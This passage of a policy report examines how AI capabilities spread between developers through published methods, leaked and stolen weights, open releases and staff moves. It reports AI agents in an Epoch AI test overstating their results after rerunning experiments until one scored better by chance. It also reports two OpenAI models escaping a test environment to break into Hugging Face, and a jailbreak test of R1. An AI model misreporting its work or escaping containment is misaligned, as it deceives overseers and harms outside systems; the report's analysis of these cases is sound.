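| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method and settings | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | About an eighth of GPT-3's cost |
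| AlphaFold 2, end of 2020 | An outline | RoseTTAFold | About 7 months | About half |
| o1, September 2024 | That reinforcement learning on reasoning works | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Perhaps a tenth |

DeepSeek was the fastest of these followers, although it had the least information. Secrecy did not help it, but by 2024 followers had more money, chips and experienced staff than in 2017, and they were watching the leaders closely. There are too few cases to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of being ready to use it.

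### DeepSeek's methods in other developers' models

DeepSeek published R1's weights and its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in 2024. GRPO simplifies PPO, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the one in training, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. With GRPO, the model instead answers each question several times, 16 in R1's case, and the algorithm compares the answers. Each answer's advantage is

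Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek found that PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO mainly saves memory and effort.

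Eight weeks after R1's release, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (2025), which shows how far a follower can fall short of the original result even with a published algorithm. They applied plain GRPO to the 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. Their model scored 30% on the AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's. Other groups had struggled similarly, and the researchers suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details.

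Five changes raised their score to 50%, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The last change, dropping questions that the model always or never answered correctly, produced the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. Every answer to such a question has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. They also stopped penalising answers just for running over the length limit, because some of the cut-off reasoning was sound.

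The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers also raised the limit on how far one update can increase a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unusual ideas rarely become common and the model's answers become nearly identical. The researchers had to find their own solution by experiment, and raised the limit to 28%. DeepSeek had apparently met the same problem. A later, expanded version of its paper calls this setting crucial and gives a value of 10 for one stage of R1's training, fifty times the usual 0.2.

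The team also had to assemble its own 17,000 mathematics problems, many of which it reworded so that a program could easily check the answers. All of this took only weeks. The team then released its code and data, which spared the next team to reproduce the method most of the work.

In April 2025, *VAPO* (2025) brought back PPO's second model and beat DAPO's results. By May, there had been enough attempts to replicate R1 for a survey of them, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In June, the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of GRPO. A year later, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used DAPO as its default algorithm, so an American method had returned to general use after passing through two Chinese companies.

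DeepSeek's latent attention reduces the memory a language model needs while running. As the model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and in long texts these numbers take up a lot of a chip's memory. Latent attention compresses them into a much shorter list. Moonshot adopted the method for Kimi K2, and because DeepSeek had published it, larger companies could use it too. AI Under Heaven cites it as an example of Chinese developers leading research on efficiency.

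### Leading developers publish less

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave test results but, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Cottier had predicted a few months earlier, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would become more closed. The leading American companies now usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes its abilities, risks and safeguards but includes little about its training. Chinese developers often publish more about their training, though *DAPO* shows that their reports have gaps too.

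A developer can also publish late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays probably slowed others down significantly.

If his account of GPT-3 is right, withholding details mostly slows smaller followers, because the strongest rivals can work out the details once they know the method is worth pursuing. Publishing a paper may therefore add little to the risk from those rivals, while launching the product adds more. A rule that holds developers responsible only for what they publish would miss the effect of the launch.

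### Whether AI agents can reinvent a withheld method

Secrecy would protect a method much less if followers' AI agents could reinvent it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and used two models that had never seen the paper on that technique, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a technique that would beat a strong baseline.

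Neither agent came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for the slower training of Sol's technique. That technique was an adaptation of known methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. A follower that relied on such agents would have to check everything they reported.

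Two newer models had probably seen the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

For now, withholding a method offers real protection against agents working alone. But the test covered only one technique, and the agents had less information and help than a rival developer usually would. A rival knows roughly what the leader's new model can do, and its human researchers can steer the agents and discard bad results. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the protection may not last.

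### Safety methods spread too

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepSeek used a version of it for R1. It trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, and used both in the last stage of training. DeepSeek also tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and concluded that, without external filters, the model was about as safe as GPT-4o. Other companies' published work probably made R1 safer, although the same feedback methods also made it more useful.

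Published warnings can also help other developers avoid mistakes. DeepSeek reported that when it trained its model too long on the helpfulness scores, the scores rose but the model got worse at programming. It therefore used those scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps.

In the earlier two-firm example, B's risk rose from 0.3% to 0.9% when it adopted A's advance. If A also published a safeguard that B used to reduce its risk to 0.6%, A's but-for contribution would fall from 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points. A rule that counted only the capabilities A spread would give A no credit for the safeguard.

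Developers who reproduce a method's capability training do not always reproduce its safety training. DAPO reproduced R1's training on mathematics problems, with a reward based only on correct answers and answer length, and had no safety stage. This made sense for a research project on mathematics, but anyone who builds on it has to add safety training separately. Safety tests may spread more easily than training methods, because outsiders can run them without the developer's help. The replication survey lists a safety assessment of R1 that other researchers published within months.

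### Reproduction or independent discovery

Some of these followers may have been about to make the same advance anyway. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve its models at mathematics when it published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have persuaded DeepSeek to scale up this work, or may only have hurried the release. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, which makes it even harder to say what the announcement contributed.

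Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented o1's approach within about two weeks. If this is true, Anthropic had probably already developed most of what it needed, and the announcement of o1 sped up Anthropic's own reasoning model very little. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the date OpenAI finished is uncertain too.

Cottier is one of the few researchers to estimate what would have happened without publication. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. That range is too wide to show whether publication sped up other developers substantially or hardly at all.

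Some cases leave better evidence of copying. Baek and colleagues said which ideas they took from DeepMind. EleutherAI used GPT-3's published settings, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* uses DAPO's exact limits of 0.20 and 0.28, which another team would be unlikely to choose by coincidence. But without copying, a developer might have found an equally good setting within a week. To estimate the time saved, an investigator would need the follower's experiment records from before the announcement, and companies rarely publish those.

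## Cases of leaked, stolen and openly released models

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a follower gained from a paper. They can be more certain about what it gained from a model's weights, because anyone who has the file has all of the model's abilities. Finding out who has copies and what they have done with them is much harder.

### LLaMA and the Mistral leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. *Runaway LLaMA* lists versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

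The link led to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads the files pass pieces of them to others, so Meta had no single copy to take down. The models also became easier to run. The smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but rounding each weight to four bits cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

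Other developers built on LLaMA within weeks. On 13 March, Stanford researchers introduced Alpaca, made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. At the end of the month, a team from several universities released Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Academic groups could get LLaMA from Meta, so these projects probably didn't need the leak, but many of their users did. Vicuna's team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, which are useless without the original file that anyone could find after the leak.

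In July 2023, about four and a half months after LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta let almost anyone download a better model, Llama 2, and use it commercially. If Meta would have done this anyway, the leak only gave the public such weights a few months early. But enthusiasm for LLaMA may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2, in which case the leak had a larger effect. Nobody has publicly traced a serious attack to the leaked copies, but such a link would be hard to find because developers get no logs from models running on other people's computers.

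In late January 2024, a user of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, posted a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu. People noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. He suggested that the user credit Mistral. Hobbyists later merged miqu with other models.

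Mistral had built the leaked model by retraining Llama 2, so the leak spread Meta's work as well as Mistral's. Because the copy came from a customer, better security on Mistral's own computers would not have prevented the leak.

### Leaks of code, plans and access

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a public software registry. Anthropic had accidentally published a source map there, a debugging file that links a compressed program to its original code. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that the company had made the same mistake in February 2025. Anthropic blamed human error, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find*.

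The Claude Code leak contained 512,000 lines of code but no weights. The code connects Claude to software tools, selects what stays in the model's context during a long session and coordinates several agents. A rival could copy these techniques to get more out of its own model, but would still need a capable model. The code also revealed some of Anthropic's defences against distillation, which might help a rival evade them. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that thousands of copies appeared within hours, and that a version rewritten in other programming languages then became extremely popular.

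A few days earlier, Anthropic had exposed about 3,000 internal files, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model, according to Business Today's *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (2026). The documents described the model, Mythos, as Anthropic's most capable yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*). A rival that sees such plans learns that a large improvement is possible and may speed up its own work, as several companies did after OpenAI announced o1, but it learns little about how to make the improvement. Anthropic itself revealed Mythos in April, when it gave a small group of organisations access to the model.

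In early 2023, an intruder read an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. The intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but apparently no algorithms or training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. A rival with the necessary staff and chips could use such details much as it would use what a new employee remembers from working at OpenAI.

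People sometimes gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. This was possible because the weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would worry most that someone had used the key for distillation, since cancelling the key would not recover answers the models had already given.

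### Thefts of weights

As of early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a flagship model's weights. In the second quarter of 2026, however, extortionists stole proprietary models, source code and prompts from other organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. One victim, a healthcare organisation, lost its own AI models and drug research, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*. The thieves wanted a ransom, so these cases provide little evidence of what a rival developer could do with a stolen model.

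In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups of the kind governments back. Its September report describes a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targets AI research at universities and medical and military research institutions in North America. This is espionage against AI research, but not a known attempt to steal a leading company's model weights.

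### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it probably stops | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 and a few weeks |
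| 3 | Criminal syndicates and many insiders | Ten people, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | A hundred people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, $1 billion and several years |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

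Anthropic's own account is consistent with that rating. According to ai.rud.is, the company says in its August 2026 risk report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

Anthropic's controls include requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave its network. The speed limit helps because the weights are large. If any transfer above one megabyte a second set off an alarm, a thief would need about 35 days to copy three terabytes without triggering it.

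Such controls may not cover every computer that holds the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud provider's systems. According to the post, Anthropic's security staff replied that a change to the policy had already put sophisticated insiders outside its scope. The post's author took "sophisticated insiders" to include executives at the cloud providers. If a thief took the weights through a cloud provider, a regulator would have to decide how much responsibility belonged to the provider.

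Leading developers' safety policies promise to protect models against more sophisticated thieves as the models become more dangerous, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But stricter access controls can slow research, and the companies are racing each other, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. Anthropic told the Financial Times that stopping state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

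Anthropic's report also describes Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. Followers can't buy Model 2's answers, so theft is one of the few ways they could get its abilities. thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad, and criticises Anthropic for not trying to protect it from theft by states.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. A state that can no longer get what it wants through false accounts may decide that a break-in is worth the effort and risk.

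### Deliberate releases

Within about a week of R1's release in January 2025, Hugging Face users had derived more than 500 models from it. Alibaba's Qwen family is used even more widely as a base. In August 2025, more than 40% of new derivative language models on Hugging Face started from a Qwen model, compared with about 15% for Meta's Llama. An error in one widely used Qwen model could therefore affect hundreds of developers. Hidden traits are also more likely to pass between models that share a base.

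American and European companies also release strong models. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A trillion-parameter model is far too large for a laptop, so most people who want to run one have to rent chips. The rental company may be able to stop a dangerous use even though the developer can't.

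Deleting every copy of a released model's original file would not undo the release once people have started building on it. Other developers compress the weights, merge them with those of other models or train them further. The resulting files have different weights but keep most of the original's abilities. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the original developer cannot see who is breaking it.

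New owners can also retrain the model to change its refusals and other behaviors learned late in training, while keeping its knowledge from pre-training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned about as well as before. Many people welcomed this change, but DeepSeek could not have prevented it, nor could it prevent changes that make the model more dangerous.

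A developer has more influence before it releases a model than afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use such information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering offers less protection against someone who already has the right documents.

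### What open weights add in dangerous fields

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested what a hostile owner could do with it by training it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The trained model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous in either field. It did slightly better in biology than other open models, so the release may have added a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models.

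In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards of several models with a common trick for getting around refusals. An updated version of R1 complied with 94% of the clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Compliance alone doesn't show that an answer would help a criminal do something new.

In biology, specialised tools may matter more than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review that rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

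These measurements are mostly from 2025, and open models have improved a lot since then. By August 2026, a security blogger at ai.rud.is considered the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations because of its hacking skills. This is one person's opinion, not a test result. If it is right, restricting Mythos 5 now protects much less than it did at first.

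### The case for openness

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis sent no stolen credentials or attack data outside its systems.

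GLM 5.2 helped the defenders because it answered questions that the closed models refused, and it could help an attacker for the same reason. If the US agencies are right that Z.AI distilled American models, some of the capability that Hugging Face relied on may have come from the companies whose models refused. Charging originators for the harm that spillovers cause would not account for this kind of benefit.

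Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat*. Safety research partly supports his view. The studies of how distillation weakens refusals and passes on hidden traits depended on models that outsiders could retrain, and a developer's text interface rarely allows retraining. Outsiders can also check an open model's behaviour without its developer's permission.

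Open weights also leave fewer decisions to a handful of companies and governments. When Anthropic disabled its newest models worldwide in June 2026 after new American restrictions, its customers lost access. A company running a downloaded model could not have lost access this way. An open letter that summer defended the importance of open-weight models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses it alongside another letter calling for control over the pace of AI development.

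The main objection is that nobody can choose who benefits. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that Chinese companies have worse safety practices than American ones, and that their releases risk giving criminals and terrorists dangerous capabilities. Supervised research access would preserve some of the scientific benefits with less of this danger, but would do little to spread power more widely.

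### Control and foresight in a release, a leak and a theft

| | Intended release | Careless leak | Theft by a capable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | Anyone | Usually anyone, once the leaker posts them | One government and whoever it chooses |
| When the originator knows | Beforehand | Often within days | Perhaps never |
| Preparing the model for hostile owners | It can filter data and test the model first | Only if it planned for a leak | Only if it planned for a theft |
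| What it can do afterwards | Warn people and help defenders | The same, and request takedowns | Nothing until it discovers the theft |

A state may keep a stolen model secret, which also keeps it away from criminals. But the state can then modify and use the model without anyone outside preparing a defence. After a public leak or release, defenders at least know what attackers might have and can test the same model.

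The risk an originator should expect to add also differs between open release and theft. In the earlier two-firm example, B's risk rose by 0.6 percentage points when it adopted A's advance. If A posts its weights knowing that B will use them, A should expect to add the full 0.6 points. If A guards the weights and there is a 5% chance that B steals them that year, A should expect to add 0.03 points, and better security that halves the chance would lower that to 0.015. If B does steal the weights, the added risk is the same 0.6 points as under open release.

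Meta gave LLaMA to many outside researchers, and each additional person with a copy made a leak more likely. Meta could therefore have expected a leak even though it did not intend one. Similarly, a developer that says it cannot stop capable states from stealing its models can hardly call such a theft unforeseeable. It can still argue that no competitor would have stopped the theft either, but that excuse is weaker if it could have delayed building the model until its security improved.

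### Thefts that nobody reports

The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files, and the Claude Code leak because Anthropic published the code by mistake. Extortionists reveal their thefts when they threaten to publish what they took. Spies have strong reasons to keep their thefts secret, so the thefts that could matter most are the least likely to become public.

Victims may not notice a theft, or may not report it. Some of UNC6508's intrusions went undetected for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach in April of that year, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2024.

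The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. If each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, the probability that three thefts would all stay secret would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Nobody knows the real chance, and the number of thefts may well be zero. A policy framework from Anthropic (2026) would count unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident. Such a rule could reveal thefts that companies have detected but not disclosed, though not those they have failed to detect.

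A state that stole a model might also hide the theft. If its companies' models suddenly improved, outsiders would probably attribute this to distillation, published methods or good engineering. If the state used the stolen model only for intelligence work, outsiders would see no improvement.

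## Evidence on researchers changing employers

Job moves are easier to observe than espionage because researchers usually list each new job on their online profiles. Economists can therefore count moves between companies fairly well, but it is much harder to find out what information each person took to the new employer.

### Skills, secrets and files

O'Reagan writes in *Who owns a scientist's mind?* that managers of industrial scientists in the late 1990s feared losing skills, deep knowledge of the company's processes, and relationships with other technical staff, rather than the theft of patent documents. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write all of it down. In an AI laboratory, tacit knowledge includes the ability to notice early that a training run is going wrong and to judge which experiments to skip.

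Some people also take files. Copying confidential files to a private account can lead to a trade-secret lawsuit or prosecution, whereas general skill and experience belong to the worker. A specific secret is protected even if someone carries it only in memory, and in principle this protection covers the knowledge that an approach fails. But a company would find it very hard to prove that a former employee skipped an experiment because of something they learned in their old job.

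Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that the law can only partly stop knowledge from spreading when people change jobs, because it is very hard to define one item of information sharply enough to tell it apart from similar ones. Arrow also noted that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. A company can avoid part of this problem by hiring a researcher, because it can pay for their future work without anyone pricing a particular secret.

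Arrow argues that society makes the best use of existing information when it is free to everyone, although inventors then have little reason to produce more. His argument concerns useful inventions, but freely distributing knowledge that helps people build something dangerous may do more harm than good.

Know-how can also spread without anyone changing jobs. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes engineers who need unpublished, specialised knowledge. The people most likely to have it often work for a direct competitor, so the engineers ask them. Epoch AI lists gossip among AI researchers as one way that advances reach other laboratories. A study that counts only job changes will miss these conversations.

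### How soon rivals find out

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how quickly their technological information leaked. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

These averages cover all the ways rivals learn, so they don't measure how much came from departing staff. They also come from older industries. A year would be slow for AI, where DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 in about four months.

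A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its patents didn't disclose. Hiring some of the innovator's engineers is one way to get that know-how, so it could save an imitator the most when written descriptions are of little help.

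### What companies learn by hiring

Economists often use patents to study what companies learn from the people they hire, because a patent cites earlier patents that it builds on. If a company cites an engineer's former employer more often after hiring the engineer, it has probably learned something from the hire. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. It found that engineers were more likely to transfer knowledge when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew. By that logic, a company new to large language models might learn more from one experienced hire than a leading laboratory that already uses similar methods would.

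A firm can also learn from the company that hires its former staff. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of companies that had hired their staff. This may be because former colleagues keep talking, or because firms pay more attention to the companies their staff join.

People who change jobs are not a random sample. *Markets for Inventors* found that the quality of an IBM inventor's work was one factor that affected the chance that another company would hire that inventor away. A company that improves after hiring exceptional people may owe its progress to their talent, which they would have had regardless of their previous employer.

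Norwegian research gives mixed answers on whether new employers get this knowledge without paying for it. In *Is Labor Mobility a Channel for Spillovers from Multinationals?*, Balsvik followed 14,400 workers who left multinational companies for other manufacturers in the 1990s. They contributed 20% more to their new plant's productivity than workers without such experience. Their pay did not fully reflect this, so the new employers got part of the benefit for free.

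*Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (Møen, 2005) found that technical staff in research-intensive firms accept lower wages early in their careers and earn more later. In effect, they pay their first employer for what they learn, which makes the spillover smaller in the economic sense. But this payment does not protect or compensate the public if the knowledge later helps someone build a dangerous model.

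### Two studies of AI workers

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both used employment histories from the data company Revelio Labs. Both identified AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
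|---|---|---|
| Job records | 460 million | 535 million |
| Years studied | 2010–2023 | 2010–2022 |
| Firms in the main analysis | 3,502 listed American firms | 3,329 listed firms in three regions |
| Measure of hiring | How AI-intensive the previous employers were | How central the firm was in the network of job moves |
| Outcome | Sales, for given inputs | Enterprise value a year later |
| Main comparison | Firms in the same industry | The same firm in different years |

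Wang and colleagues calculated the average share of AI workers at the companies each firm had hired from, weighted by the number of AI workers hired from each. If a firm hired three AI workers from a company where they make up 2% of staff and one from a company where they make up 10%, its average would be 4%. Doubling this average was associated with roughly 0.35% higher sales, after accounting for the firm's materials, capital and workforce. The effect is smaller than earlier studies found for ordinary IT workers. But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers, so the researchers conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times larger relative to the number of people involved.

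A well-run company might have higher sales and also find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues separately used two influences on hiring that should not affect sales directly: how strictly the states the hires came from enforced non-compete agreements, and the hiring patterns of the companies the workers had left. Both methods again linked hiring to higher sales, but the estimates grew so much that the researchers drew conclusions only about the direction of the effect. The second method could also mislead if a boom raised both hiring at the workers' former employers and sales at the new one.

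The study's best-known claim is that workers from "flat" companies, with few layers of management, bring the most useful knowledge. Its measure of flatness is questionable because it divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels therefore counts as far flatter than a start-up with 60 employees and three levels, so the result may partly show that hiring from large companies helps.

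Li and colleagues asked whether a firm's position in the network of job moves also matters. They measured this with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which here gives a firm a high score if it attracts workers from other high-scoring firms. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, the value of its shares plus its net debt) was about 2.3% higher the next year. This held after accounting for the firm's assets and the size of its AI workforce. The link with earnings was weaker and could have been due to chance.

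Li and colleagues also followed firms whose rank had suddenly jumped and compared each with a similar firm whose rank had not. The firms that jumped were worth about 10% more on average in the following years, though the margin of error runs from under 1% to over 20%. The two groups had been on similar paths beforehand, which makes it less likely that the firms that jumped were already pulling ahead. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a new strategy or better prospects could have attracted researchers and investors at the same time. In AI, a company that has just secured many more chips becomes a more attractive employer and is also likely to build better models, whoever it hires.

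Neither study measured what its firms' AI models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies in those years, so Wang and colleagues could include them only as firms that workers had left, and Li and colleagues excluded them. The studies make it plausible that AI know-how moves with workers, but a regulator could not use a 0.35% difference in sales to estimate how much sooner a rival built a dangerous model.

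### New laboratories and expensive recruits

In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic began with several of the few people who had trained very large models by then. It released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023.

Anthropic's founders would probably have needed longer to match GPT-3 if they hadn't worked at OpenAI. But they also had GPT-3's published method, and Anthropic raised enough money to buy the necessary compute. We can't tell from EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3 using the same paper whether experience or money mattered more, because EleutherAI had less of both.

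*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces staff moves between laboratories, with OpenAI at the centre. It also covers Mistral's three founders, who came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Two of them had helped write Meta's LLaMA paper. About five months after starting the company in April 2023, they released a 7-billion-parameter model that outperformed Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the tests Mistral reported. Their experience at Meta very likely helped, but Meta's papers were public by then, so it is hard to say how much.

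Meta tried to buy experience on a much larger scale in 2025. It reportedly offered some leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory, according to Wang and colleagues. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and Wang and colleagues cite the cuts as a sign that talented staff alone are not enough. However, the cuts spared the laboratory's newly recruited core team, so they are weak evidence about what those recruits contributed.

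Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the results of Meta's hiring were not yet clear. By December, the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The hiring had therefore not made Meta a leader, but Meta might have been even further behind without the new staff. It also had far more compute than most other developers behind the leaders, so any improvement in its models would not have been due to the recruits alone.

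### Movement in both directions

Unlike a paper or model file, which two companies can use at once, a researcher can work for only one competitor at a time. A move may therefore slow the old employer down while it helps the new one. In the earlier two-firm example, B's risk rose by 0.6 percentage points when it adopted A's advance. If B instead gained the advance by hiring A's team, and A's risk fell from 0.4% to 0.3% because its work slowed, total risk would rise by 0.5 points.

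Researchers also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute by copying advances, whether through new hires or in other ways.

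The people who move often know a lot about safety. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, and both took that experience to Anthropic. Their co-author Jan Leike worked at DeepMind, then led safety research at OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2024. Hiring such people may make a company's models both more capable and safer. A regulator that counted only the added capability would overstate the risk from the move.

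### Lawsuits and a prosecution

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of taking trade secrets. A month later, it also sued OpenAI. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

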